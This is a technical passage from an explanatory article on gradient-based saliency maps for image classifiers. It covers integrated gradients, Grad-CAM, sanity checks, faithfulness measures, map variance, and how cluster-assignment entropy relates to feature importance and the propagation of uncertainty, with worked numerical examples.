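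*w*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σ*ᵢ* ∂*z*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*),  map(*i*) = ReLU(Σₖ *w*ₖ *A*ₖ(*i*)).

The ReLU removes negative values, so the map shows only evidence for the class. In our example, suppose the encoder outputs min(*x*₁, 1) in a "car" channel and *x*₂ in a "person" channel. The two channels are then 1 and 0 at the car's position, and 0 and 1 at the person's position. The head multiplies the channels by 4 and 1 and adds everything up. The weights are therefore 4 and 1, and the map's value is 4 at the car and 1 at the person.

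| Method | Car | Person | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 1 | Local sensitivity |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 | A share of the output, exact only in special cases |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 4 | 1 | A share of the change from the baseline |
| Grad-CAM | 4 | 1 | A share of the output if the head is a weighted sum, otherwise a mixture |

The reservation about Grad-CAM matters for heads like the one Shetty and colleagues tested, which keeps only the largest value in each channel. Suppose a channel has the value 3 at the car and 2 at the person, and the logit is the larger of the two. The derivatives are 1 and 0, so the channel's weight is their average, 0.5. Grad-CAM therefore gives the car 1.5 and the person 1, even though erasing the person's value would not change the logit.

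### Why sensitivity and share are different things

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses "local attribution" for the effect of an infinitesimal change and "global attribution" for the effect of a feature relative to a baseline. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) prove that a map with one score per input cannot, in general, measure both.

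The proof concerns piecewise-linear functions, which include networks built with ReLU. Such a function divides the space of inputs into areas, and within each area the output is **w** · **x** + *b*, with fixed slopes **w** and a fixed constant *b*. A sensitivity map should stay the same throughout an area, because the slopes do. A complete map, together with the input, should be enough to recover the output. With *D* inputs, the function has *D* slopes and one constant, but the map has only *D* scores. If the scores stay fixed within an area, they cannot represent both the slopes and the constant.

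Integrated gradients is complete, so it cannot have the other property. In an example by Srinivas and Fleuret, the output is *x*₁ + 3*x*₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ when both are greater than 1. The gradient is (3, 1) at the inputs (1.5, 1.5), (2, 2) and (4, 4), so the function is three times as sensitive to *x*₁ as to *x*₂ at each of them. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives the scores (2.5, 3.5), (4, 4) and (10, 6). The ranking reverses because a larger fraction of the path to the nearer point lies where *x*₂ has the larger coefficient.

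They solve this by also scoring the network's biases, the constants that each layer adds. In a ReLU network, the output equals the sum of gradient times input over all inputs, plus the sum of gradient times bias over all biases. Our small function has this form because min(*x*₁, 1) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*₁). At the photograph's values, the inputs account for 1 point and the constant in front of the ReLU for the other 4. The scores add up exactly to the output, but the car's contribution is assigned to a constant. In image networks, the biases act at every position, so Srinivas and Fleuret can draw the biases' contributions as maps and add them to the input's map.

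A region's share can be correct without showing whether strengthening that region slightly would raise or lower the output. If the car term in our function instead rose to 5 at *x*₁ = 1 and then fell to 4 at *x*₁ = 2, integrated gradients would still give the car 4 points, but strengthening the car pattern would lower the logit. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows more generally that, for any score a complete and linear method could give a feature, models with that score can behave quite differently near the input. The share alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a slightly clearer car would raise the logit.

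### When a decisive region has no slope

The plain gradient is zero on the car because of saturation. The car pattern raises the logit only until its contribution reaches a limit, and the photograph contains more of the pattern than it takes to reach that limit. The gradient measures only the effect of small changes to the input, and small changes to the car no longer affect the logit, so the heatmap is blank on the car and bright on the person.

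Real saturation is usually gradual. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) illustrates it with an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the input. On the standard curve 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), the slope at *x* = 6 is about 0.0025, roughly a hundredth of the slope at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that saturation leads plain gradients to highlight irrelevant features.

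A related problem arises with images, where removing one pixel rarely matters. In Srinivas and Fleuret's example, a bicycle is still recognisable if any one pixel is removed, but not if a wheel is. Adding up the sensitivities of the wheel's pixels therefore may not predict the effect of removing the wheel.

Integrated gradients avoids saturation if its path crosses the steep part of the function. Grad-CAM differentiates only the part of the network after the chosen layer, so it avoids saturation that happens before that layer. But if the head flattens the total evidence, Grad-CAM's weights also shrink towards zero.

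### Logits, probabilities and a function added to every logit

A saliency map also depends on whether the derivative is that of the logit or of the probability. For class *i*, with logits *z*ⱼ and probabilities *p*ⱼ, the derivative of the probability is

∂*pᵢ*/∂*x* = *pᵢ* (∂*zᵢ*/∂*x* − Σⱼ *p*ⱼ ∂*z*ⱼ/∂*x*).

Suppose the only classes are "car" and "van", each with a probability of 0.5, and strengthening a wheel raises the "car" logit at a rate of 3 and the "van" logit at a rate of 4. For "car", the wheel scores +3 on the logit map and −0.25 on the probability map. Both scores are correct, because the wheel is evidence for a car but stronger evidence for a van.

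*A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) makes the same point about whole images, where the probability of a class can fall because there is less evidence for it or because another class becomes more likely. For an elephant photograph, the three most probable classes were all types of elephant. The logit maps for such similar classes generally looked much alike, but the probability maps differed.

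Maps computed from probabilities can separate objects better than maps computed from logits. *Score-CAM* (2019) describes a method that, like Grad-CAM, adds up weighted channels, but takes the weights from the network's scores instead of gradients. For an image with a dog and a cat, the "cat" map computed from logits highlighted both animals, while the one computed from probabilities distinguished them.

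Probabilities have a disadvantage: their gradients vanish when the network is confident, as Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand show in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*. In the wheel example, if the probability of "car" rises to 0.99, the score shrinks from −0.25 to about −0.01. With two classes, every region's score shrinks by the same factor, so a heatmap scaled to its own maximum looks unchanged, but small numerical disturbances affect it more.

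Logits avoid this but have a deeper problem, which Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) describe in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Take any function *g* of the input and add it to every logit. The probability of "car" becomes

e^(*z*_car + *g*) / (e^(*z*_car + *g*) + e^(*z*_van + *g*)),

and the factor e^*g* cancels. Every probability stays the same for every input, but each logit's gradient now includes the gradient of *g*. If *g* is 10 times the brightness of a patch of sky, the sky gets 10 extra points on the map of every class and may outshine the car. Nobody could discover the change from the network's predictions. Integrated gradients inherits the problem if one applies it to logits, and so does Grad-CAM if *g* acts through the features.

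The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so *g* has no effect on it. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because a network's logits also form a rough model of what images of each class look like. The gradient of the "car" logit would then show which changes make the picture more typical of cars, whether or not the classifier needs them to tell cars from other things.

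To test this, they trained four versions of an 18-layer network on small images from 100 classes. One was trained normally, two had training terms that strengthened the implicit image model, and one had a term that weakened it. They then replaced the pixels ranked lowest in each map with the image's average colour and measured how much accuracy remained. Maps from the two networks with a strengthened image model were best at identifying pixels that could be replaced with little loss of accuracy, and maps from the network with a weakened one were worst.

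Srinivas and Fleuret also used the gradients of all four networks to choose which pixels to replace in the ordinary network's input. The strengthened networks' gradients worked better than the ordinary network's own. Taking maps from a different network should not improve a method that explains a particular network, so this supports the idea that the maps partly describe the data. Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that the experiment does not explain why ordinary training would produce an implicit image model.

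*Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) shows that input gradients can be altered in practice without changing the classifier's accuracy. An extra training term pushed them towards an arbitrary patch in the top left corner. The term targeted only the input gradients, but the Grad-CAM maps became uninterpretable as well.

Srinivas and Fleuret recommend avoiding logit gradients. Users can instead differentiate the difference between two logits, such as "car" minus "van". The function *g* cancels in this difference, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. The difference does not flatten just because one probability approaches 1. The user has to choose the competing class, and the map explains why the network scored "car" higher than that class.

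### Sanity checks and later evaluations

Saliency maps often look convincing because they follow the outlines of objects. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that a simple edge detector, which uses no trained network, can produce images that look much like some saliency maps. They therefore proposed two tests of whether a map depends on what the network has learned.

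One test replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. The other trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its importance maps with those of one trained on the correct labels. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values during the backward pass, stayed almost the same when the weights were randomised.

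Integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed a bird's outline after several blocks of layers had random weights, because both methods multiply by the image. But the signs of the scores changed almost as soon as the randomization began. A heatmap of absolute values would not show this change.

The test results depend on the task as well as the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation then passed. Passing is also a low bar, since even a map of noise would pass if it changed with the weights. Researchers still use the randomisation test as a minimum requirement. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports it alongside other measures because a method may do well on those even if its maps are largely independent of the model.

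The other measures test either localisation or faithfulness. Localisation measures check whether the map highlights the labelled object. *SVD-Fusion CAM* notes that they penalise a faithful map if the classifier relies on the object's surroundings. Faithfulness measures remove or restore regions in order of importance and track how the output changes. They don't need labelled regions, but they give the network images unlike any it was trained on.

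The two families can favour different maps. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compared Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++, a variant whose maps fitted tightly around the fingers. When only the region highlighted by Grad-CAM++ remained visible, the network's confidence fell by 97.4% on average, because the network also used the rest of the hand. The broader Grad-CAM maps described its behaviour better. But this measure favours broad maps anyway, since a map that covers the whole image causes no drop.

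Small decisions in a faithfulness test can affect its result. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, points to the size of the removed pieces, what replaces them, and whether the test tracks the predicted class or the correct one. Srinivas and Fleuret advise measuring changes in probability or accuracy, since a change in one logit may come from *g* alone. Earlier work cited in the MRI study retrained networks after removing the pixels that each method ranked as important. Several methods did about as well as random rankings, but a retrained network may use parts of the image that the original ignored. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that common faithfulness measures correlate only weakly, and that the best method on one is often the worst on another. It therefore recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree.

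Better measures would not remove every difficulty. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (ranking every pair of features) when features are strongly correlated. The proof starts from the fact that equally good models can rely on different features. If people and cars nearly always appear together, one network may rely more on the person and another more on the car. Using the same ranking for both networks would then be wrong about one of them. To avoid this, a method has to change the ranking between networks or leave the pair unranked. The detailed results concern tree-based models and a form of linear regression, but neighbouring pixels and objects that often appear together are strongly correlated too.

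### How much the map itself varies

Networks with similar accuracy can produce different gradient maps for the same image. Woerl and colleagues trained 30 copies of a ResNet18 with different random starting weights on photographs from ten classes, and all reached between 87.4% and 89.1% accuracy. For each image, they divided the size of the average map by the size of the standard deviation across the 30 maps. The average ratio for plain logit gradients was 0.59, so the differences between the networks were about 70% larger than the pattern they shared.

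For the same network and photographs, the ratio was about 0.7 for integrated gradients and 2.4 for Grad-CAM at the last layers. Grad-CAM was the only method to exceed 1 in any of the main comparisons, although it reached only 0.8 with another network on smaller images. Its coarse grid may help by leaving out fine detail that differs between networks. In a separate comparison, using the same starting weights for every copy raised the ratio for plain gradients from 0.69 to 0.83, so the random order of the training data also matters.

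The networks may really use different features, so the variation does not mean that the individual maps are wrong. Some of the variation may come from differences in *g*, because Woerl and colleagues used logits, but the experiments do not separate this cause. Averaging the maps of 30 networks improves the ratio by a factor of about 5.5. The average helps identify which features of the data tend to matter, but checking a particular network requires that network's own map, even if it is unusual.

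Networks that are similarly certain of a prediction can still have different importance maps. This happened in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026), where several networks with the same design correctly identified a disturbance in an electrical signal with similar predictive entropy.

Training dozens of networks takes a lot of computation, so in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2025) instead draw many sets of weights from a probability distribution and compute a map for each. One way to do this is dropout, which switches off random parts of a trained network. They then summarise each pixel's scores by a percentile. The 5th percentile is high only if about 95% of the maps score the pixel highly, while the 95th can be high if only a few do.

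One test of this used images of lung tissue in which pathologists had marked cancer cells. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, agreement with the marks was 0.61 at the 5th percentile, 0.66 for the average map and 0.72 at the 99th percentile. High percentiles therefore cover more of the marked cells, but the differences are modest, and agreement with a pathologist does not prove that the network used those cells. Low percentiles help to find features the network relies on consistently, including ones it should not use. For a network trained to recognise horses, at least 95% of the maps gave high importance to a photographer's watermark.

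Bykov and colleagues prove that, for plain and integrated gradients, the average of the importance maps equals the importance map of the average output. Because an average can hide distinct patterns, they also cluster the maps, and they find seven groups for one picture of trousers. Assignment entropy also uses clusters, but of feature vectors rather than whole importance maps.

The variation also depends on the method used to sample the weights. Bykov and colleagues say their conclusions hold only for the approximation they chose. Pituk et al. (2025) found in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave like Bayesian Models?* that common approximations do not update consistently as new data arrive. A variance map made with dropout may therefore differ from one made with separately trained networks.

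However it is computed, a variance map over saliency shows how much estimates of a region's effect on the output vary, not how uncertain the region's representation is. Suppose two heads share one encoder, and the person's vector lies exactly on the "people" centroid, far from all others. The assignment entropy is practically zero, but if the person's slope is +1 with one head and −1 with the other, the variance of the saliency scores is 1. If the vector instead lies halfway between two centroids and both heads give the person a slope of 3, the assignment entropy is 1 bit, but the variance is 0.

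### How certainly a pixel matters to a representation

The two are easiest to confuse when the map explains the representation itself. Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, measure how important each pixel is to the single feature vector that an encoder produces for a whole image. They cover random parts of the image, compute the vector again and measure its similarity *s* to the original. If *M* is the visibility of a pixel, from 0 for hidden to 1 for fully visible, its importance and uncertainty are

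*R* = average of *s* · *M*,  *U* = average of (*s* − *R*)² · *M*,

over many random masks. A pixel is important if the vector tends to stay similar when that pixel is visible. RELAX involves no class and no head, so a high *R* for the person does not show that the person affects the "car" score. Nor does a high *U* show that the person's own vector is ambiguous. It means that the similarity varied widely between masks that left the pixel visible.

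Wickstrøm and colleagues use 3,000 masks, which by their formula keeps the error in *R* below about 0.03 with 99% probability. They state a bound of 0.01, but that would take about 26,500 masks.

In *REPEAT*, Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues (2024) argue that a pixel can be certainly important even if its score varies. Suppose every pixel with a score above 2 counts as important, and two pixels have scores of 5.6 ± 0.1 and 5.6 ± 1.2. RELAX would give the second pixel a much higher uncertainty, although even its 95% range stays above 3. REPEAT therefore computes ten RELAX maps and checks how often each pixel exceeds a threshold, by default the map's average score. If a pixel exceeds the threshold with probability *p*, its uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0 when the maps all agree and highest, at 0.25, when half of them count the pixel as important.

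The formula that Wickstrøm and colleagues apply differs from the original definition. Before averaging, they multiply each "important" vote by the pixel's score divided by the highest score in the map. A pixel that exceeds the threshold in all ten maps, with half the maximum score each time, therefore gets *p* = 0.5 and the maximum uncertainty, even though its importance is certain by the original definition. To measure uncertainty as originally defined, a user would count the votes without these weights.

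Wickstrøm and colleagues also tested whether the uncertainty rises for unfamiliar images. They compared everyday photographs with satellite images, using two encoders trained on everyday photographs. On their scale, 0.5 is chance level and 1 means that the satellite images reliably had the higher uncertainty. REPEAT scored 1.00 and 0.97 on the two encoders. RELAX scored 0 on both, so its uncertainty was reliably lower for the satellite images. The variation of integrated gradients under random changes to the input scored 0.998 on one encoder and 0.002 on the other, so it was reliably higher for satellite images with one encoder and reliably lower with the other.

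## Why the two measurements can disagree

Assignment entropy and gradient-based importance share only one input, the feature vectors. Entropy also depends on the centroids and *β*, and importance also depends on the head, so changing any of these can change every score on one measure without changing any on the other. For example, switching to the head that counts people changes the importance scores but not the entropies.

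### Two regions and three heads

A small example shows this in numbers. Suppose k-means has placed one centroid at (0, 0), for car bodies, and another at (2, 0), for people, and *β* = 1. Region A is a blurred strip where the person's coat overlaps the car door, and its feature vector is (1, 0). Its squared distance to each centroid is 1, so its cluster probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, and its entropy is 1 bit. Region B is the car's bonnet, with the vector (0, 0). Its squared distances are 0 and 4, so

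*p*₁ = 1/(1 + e^(−4)) = 0.982,  *p*₂ = 0.018,

and its entropy is 0.13 bits. The encoder describes A ambiguously and B clearly.

Let the head compute the "car" logit as a weighted sum of the two vectors:

*y* = **w**_A · **z**_A + **w**_B · **z**_B.

The gradient of *y* with respect to a region's vector is then that region's list of weights, which is the same for every image. The importance score is the length of this gradient. The three heads in the table share an encoder, so A's entropy is 1 bit and B's is 0.13 bits in every row. The last two columns give the size of the change in *y* when a region's vector moves from one centroid to the other.

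| Head | **w**_A | **w**_B | Importance of A | Importance of B | Effect of switching A | Effect of switching B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 3) | (0, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With head 1, the output depends on the clear region, B, and not on the ambiguous region, A, so the two heatmaps are opposites. With head 2, both heatmaps are bright on A and dark on B. The encoder is the same in both cases.

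Head 3 produces the same pair of heatmaps as head 2, but its output doesn't depend on whether A's vector is at the "people" centroid or the "car bodies" centroid. The output depends strongly on A's second coordinate, and the two centroids differ only in the first. A researcher who saw the two matching maps might conclude that the network's decision depends on how the ambiguity in A is resolved, which is true for head 2 but not for head 3.

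Heads 1 and 2 give the two regions different weights, which is not possible at every layer of a network. Many image classifiers average the last layer's vectors over all positions and apply a single list of weights to the average. Every region then has the same gradient at that layer, so the plain gradient map cannot match an entropy map that varies across regions. Regions have different gradients at earlier layers, or when the head treats positions differently.

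Scores that measure a region's share of the output can still vary between regions in such a classifier. A region's share is **w** · **z**, ignoring the division by the number of positions. If **w** is (3, 0), the shares are 0 for B and 3 for A. Another region, C, on the person's face, has the vector (2, 0) and a share of 6. C lies exactly on the "people" centroid, so its entropy is 0.13 bits, the same as B's. The two clear regions, B and C, therefore have the lowest and highest shares, and the ambiguous region, A, is between them.

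### Different representations behind the same output

The entropies can also change while the importance scores stay the same. Setting *β* to 0.1 raises B's entropy from 0.13 to 0.97 bits, and the map shows two almost equally ambiguous regions. Adding a third centroid at (1, 0) with *β* = 5 lowers A's entropy from 1 bit to 0.12 bits, because A now has its own cluster. With head 2, the importance scores remain 3 and 0 in both cases.

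One might object that *β* and the number of clusters are the researcher's choices, and that a better method would settle them. But a network's representation can also change while its output stays the same for every input. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study this in networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear functions. Such a network computes **W**₂**W**₁**x**, where **W**₁ produces the hidden features and **W**₂ turns them into the output. For any invertible matrix **Q**,

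(**W**₂**Q**⁻¹)(**QW**₁)**x** = **W**₂**W**₁**x**.

The new network has the features **QW**₁**x** instead of **W**₁**x**, and its second layer compensates, so the whole function and its gradient with respect to the pixels stay the same. But the distances between feature vectors, which determine the assignment entropy, generally change.

In the two-region example, we can halve the first coordinate of every feature vector and double the head's weights on that coordinate. This moves the centroids to (0, 0) and (1, 0) and raises B's entropy to 0.84 bits. Increasing *β* fourfold would undo the rise in entropy, but no single *β* could undo a change that stretches some coordinates and shrinks others.

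ReLU networks allow other changes of this kind. Braun and colleagues describe adding a "nuisance neuron", a hidden unit with arbitrary incoming weights and an outgoing weight of zero. It contributes nothing to the output, but it adds a coordinate to the feature vectors. If this coordinate is 0 at A and 2 at B, and the centroids become (0, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 2), then A's squared distances are now 1 and 5, and B's are both 4. The two regions have swapped entropies, with 0.13 bits for A and 1 bit for B, while the logit and the pixel gradients are unchanged.

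A network's hidden activations can change drastically without changing the labels it predicts. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then altered its hidden activations for 1,024 training images until a plot of them showed two elephants. They required the network's predicted label for every training image to stay the same throughout.

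Although this is possible, ordinary training is unlikely to produce elephant-shaped representations. Braun and colleagues prove that, among linear networks that solve a task equally well, those with the smallest weights have features that the training data determine up to rotations and reflections. Rotations and reflections preserve distances, so they also preserve assignment entropies if the centroids move with the features. Networks that tolerate random noise in their weights have similarly constrained features. Tolerance to input noise and good performance on new data do not constrain the features in this way.

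Training can make the representation depend on the task, which may cause entropy and importance to correlate. Still, neither map can be calculated from the other. How closely they match depends on the head and on how the network was trained, so it has to be measured for each network.

### How an uncertain feature affects the output

The two measurements meet in a third quantity, which is how much the output would vary if a region's feature vector varied. Let a region's vector shift by a small random amount **δ**, and let **g** be the gradient of the output with respect to that vector. The output then changes by about **g** · **δ**. If **Σ** is the covariance matrix of **δ**, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together, the variance of the output is

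Var(*y*) ≈ **g**ᵀ **Σ** **g**.

Measurement science has long used this formula. The US standards institute NIST calls it the law of propagation of uncertainty and applies it to quantities that a laboratory calculates from several uncertain readings. NIST calls the derivatives sensitivity coefficients and lists them separately from the uncertainties of the readings. A laboratory needs both, because a very imprecise reading adds little uncertainty to a result that barely depends on it.

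*Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation* (Postels, Ferroni and colleagues, 2019) applies the same formula to neural networks, layer by layer. The formula is exact for layers that multiply by weights and add constants, and approximate for nonlinear ones. The calculation can also start partway through the network, as *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024) notes, so we can apply it to the encoder's features and the head.

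To connect the formula to clusters, we can treat a soft assignment as doubt about which centroid correctly describes the region. The vector is then **μ**₁ with probability *p*₁ and **μ**₂ with probability *p*₂. With a linear head, the output takes two values that differ by **w** · (**μ**₁ − **μ**₂), and the variance of a two-valued quantity is the product of the probabilities times the squared difference:

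Var(*y*) = *p*₁ *p*₂ (**w** · (**μ**₁ − **μ**₂))².

For B with head 1, this gives 0.982 · 0.018 · 6² ≈ 0.64. A contributes 0 with the same head, although its entropy is almost eight times as high as B's. A contributes 0.25 · 6² = 9 with head 2 and 0 with head 3, because head 3's weights are perpendicular to the line between the centroids.

The factor *p*₁*p*₂ rises and falls with the entropy, and **w** is the gradient. Neither heatmap shows the difference between the centroids, so no one can work out the variance from the two maps alone. Suppose the centroids represented two slightly different car doors and were only 0.2 apart. A vector halfway between them would still have an entropy of 1 bit, but with the weights (3, 0) its contribution would be 0.25 · 0.6² = 0.09 instead of 9.

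With more than two clusters, the same reasoning gives

Var(*y*) = Σₖ *p*ₖ (**w** · **μ**ₖ)² − (Σₖ *p*ₖ **w** · **μ**ₖ)².

This is the variance of the outputs that the different centroids would produce. It is small whenever all the plausible clusters have nearly the same effect on the output, no matter how many there are.

In one case, the entropy map does rank regions by their contribution to the output's variance. If the head averages all positions and applies a single list of weights, the term **w** · (**μ**₁ − **μ**₂) is the same for every region. If there are two clusters and this term is not zero, the contributions differ only through *p*₁*p*₂, which orders the regions exactly as entropy does. The plain gradient map for the same layer is uniform, so only the entropy map shows which regions contribute more to the variance.

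A researcher can also look for clusters that matter to the head. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) find two directions in feature space for each concept, such as "sky" or "wheel". The decoding direction detects where in an image the concept is present. Shifting a feature vector along the encoding direction adds more of the concept, and the effect on the output shows whether the network uses that concept. As with the variance formula, both factors are needed to calculate how much a concept in one patch contributes to a class, so they multiply the class's response to the encoding direction by the concept's strength in the patch, as measured with the decoding direction.

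Doumanoglou and colleagues also add to their search a training term that links the two kinds of uncertainty. They shift all the patches of an image to the point where every concept detector is undecided, and favour directions for which the network's prediction then becomes uncertain too. Their hypothesis is that uncertain predictions accompany ambiguous concepts. If this held for any set of clusters, the extra term would be unnecessary. K-means has no such term, so its clusters may be ambiguous in ways that don't affect the prediction.

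### When the variance formula fails

The encoder computes one vector for each region, so nothing varies when the network processes a single photograph. The formula describes what would happen if the ambiguity were resolved one way or the other. If A's vector instead represents something definite, such as a coat draped over a door, there is no ambiguity to resolve, so A contributes no variance even though its entropy is still 1 bit.

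The gradient version of the formula also requires small variations. *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (Adams and Venturi, 2026) studies networks with leaky ReLU, a version of ReLU that shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero. The formula is exact as long as no unit's input changes sign. In earlier work, Adams and Venturi found that it remained accurate for fairly large changes to the input. But when they fed a network's output back into it many times, the estimated variance grew rapidly until the predictions became unstable.

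A switch from one cluster to another can be a large change. Suppose the head computes 6 · ReLU(*a* − 1.5), where *a* is the first coordinate of A's vector. At *a* = 1 the gradient is 0, so the gradient formula gives a variance of 0. But the output is 0 at one centroid and 3 at the other, so the actual variance is 0.25 · 3² = 2.25. This is closely related to saturation, in which a decisive region has no slope. The remedy is to compute the head's output *h* with the region's vector at each centroid in turn and use

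Var(*y*) = *p*₁ *p*₂ (*h*(**μ**₁) − *h*(**μ**₂))².

This is exact for any head if the other regions stay fixed, but it intervenes on the features instead of using a gradient.

The contributions of several regions can be added up only if the regions vary independently. Suppose the same blur leaves A and a neighbouring region D tied between the same two clusters, so they would always switch together. If each has the weights (3, 0), their separate variances of 9 add up to 18, but the true variance is 36. If D's weights are (−3, 0), the two changes cancel and the true variance is 0. The full formula includes the covariances between regions. Postels and colleagues leave these out for large image networks because the full covariance matrix would take too much memory.

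*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the independence assumption can matter. In its example, one input contains the signal plus noise, and a second contains only correlated noise. The second input has no statistical relation to the correct answer, but the best linear classifier gives it a negative weight because subtracting it removes some of the noise from the first. Similarly, glare in a photograph might cover both the car and a blank wall. The wall helps to estimate the glare, even though it is unrelated to whether a car is present.

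Wilming and colleagues use noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5. If the correlation is 0.8, the noise-only input gets a weight of −1.01 when the informative input has a weight of 1. The noise in the classifier's output then has a variance of 0.29, compared with 0.8 if it used the informative input alone. The noise-only input therefore reduces the output noise, but the formula for independent inputs would give a variance of 1.31, which is an increase.

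Several researchers consider it an error for an explanation to mark such an input as important. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that several gradient-based scores reduce to the weights in a linear model, so they assign importance to inputs that contain only noise. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a similar example in which both inputs appear equally important. Wilming and colleagues require an important feature to be statistically related to the correct answer. The gradient is wrong by that definition, but it correctly shows what drives the output, since changing the wall would change the classifier's answer.

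The head's weights may also be uncertain, and the entropy map does not include that uncertainty. Adams and Venturi's formula has one term for uncertain inputs, another for uncertain weights, and two for correlations between them.

### Causes in trained networks

Four features of real networks can make the two maps disagree. These features should produce different correlations between entropy and importance. A positive correlation means that more ambiguous regions also tend to be more important.

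**The head uses few of the directions that distance measures.** K-means counts differences in all coordinates equally, while the head responds only to differences along its weights. In transformers, the type of network behind most language models, each layer adds to a running feature vector called the residual stream. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) measured the angle between the stream's main directions of variation and the direction that mattered for the prediction. The angle was about 84° on one set of inputs and about 86° on another.

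The share of the variance along one of those directions that affects the prediction is the square of the angle's cosine, which is only about 1% at 84° and 0.5% at 86°. These angles aren't evidence that the network avoids its high-variance directions, because two random directions in a space with 1,000 coordinates are typically within about 2° of a right angle. And 1% of a very large variance can still matter. But k-means mostly separates vectors along the directions in which they vary most, so its clusters may reflect differences that hardly affect the prediction. If this is the cause, the correlation should be near zero. Head 3 is the extreme case, in which the difference between clusters has no effect on the output.

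**Other regions carry the same evidence.** A car has several wheels, and a network that detects one may not need the others. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on artificial images in which objects in the centre and objects at the edge both indicated the correct label. The network reached 100% accuracy on its training images using only the objects at the edge. In such a case, an encoder could represent the central object clearly, but the object's importance would still be zero.

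Networks can also use redundant regions jointly. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) tests importance methods on inputs with two patches, either of which alone produces exactly the same output. A method that searches for the smallest sufficient region usually selects one patch, while most of the other methods assign importance to both. The plain gradient can be zero for both, because slightly weakening one patch has no effect while the other is present.

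Redundancy lowers the importance of some regions for reasons unrelated to how clearly the encoder represents them, which weakens any existing correlation between uncertainty and importance. It can also shift the correlation in either direction, depending on where the duplicated evidence is. If that evidence is mostly in clear regions, such as the wheels, these lose importance and the correlation becomes more positive.

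**Feature vectors contain information from other positions.** The entropy at a position describes the vector there, but a pixel affects the output through every vector it influences. Suppose the encoder adds half of A's local content to B's vector. Head 1 does not use A's vector, so the gradient with respect to that vector is still 0. The gradient with respect to A's local content is 0.5 · 3 = 1.5, because that content reaches the head through B. A map of pixel gradients would therefore highlight A even though it would be blank in a map of feature gradients.

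In vision transformers, patches in nearly uniform parts of an image can carry information about the class of the whole image instead of their own content (*Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, 2026). A patch of empty sky might then be decisive for the prediction "car". Developers often add registers, extra vectors that correspond to no part of the image and can hold this global information. Registers reduce the problem but may not be enough in larger networks.

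The sign of the correlation between entropy and importance depends on where the vectors that carry global information lie. If they form a tight cluster, they have low entropy and high importance, which favours a negative correlation. If they are scattered between the clusters for sky, road and wall, their entropy is high too, which favours a positive one. Mixing can also produce a positive correlation along the outlines of objects. A vector at the person's shoulder combines person and car, so its entropy is high. The pixel gradient may also be high there, but because the outline helps to identify the object rather than because the vector is ambiguous.

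**Training may teach the network to avoid noisy regions.** Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, analyse what happens when random noise disturbs a network's activations during training. For a network trained to minimise squared error, the noise has nearly the same effect as adding a penalty to the training objective. With a single output and noise in one layer, the penalty is

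½ *σ*² |**g**|²,

averaged over the training data, where *σ*² is the variance of the noise and **g** is the gradient of the output with respect to that layer's activations. This is half the output variance that the propagation formula predicts. The network can reduce the penalty by becoming less sensitive to the noisy activations. Networks that Camuto and colleagues trained with the penalty instead of the noise had similar test losses throughout training, so the approximation captures most of the effect.

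If every activation in a layer has the same noise variance, the noise doesn't favor one region over another. If the variance differs between regions, the penalty becomes ½ Σ*ᵢ* *σᵢ*² |**g***ᵢ*|², so the same sensitivity adds more to the penalty in a noisier region. Suppose regions A and B measure the same quantity, with independent noise variances of 1 and 0.25. The linear head with the smallest average error weights each region in proportion to 1/*σᵢ*², so B gets four times the weight of A. Unequal noise should therefore produce a negative correlation between uncertainty and importance, with the network relying most on what it represents most reliably.

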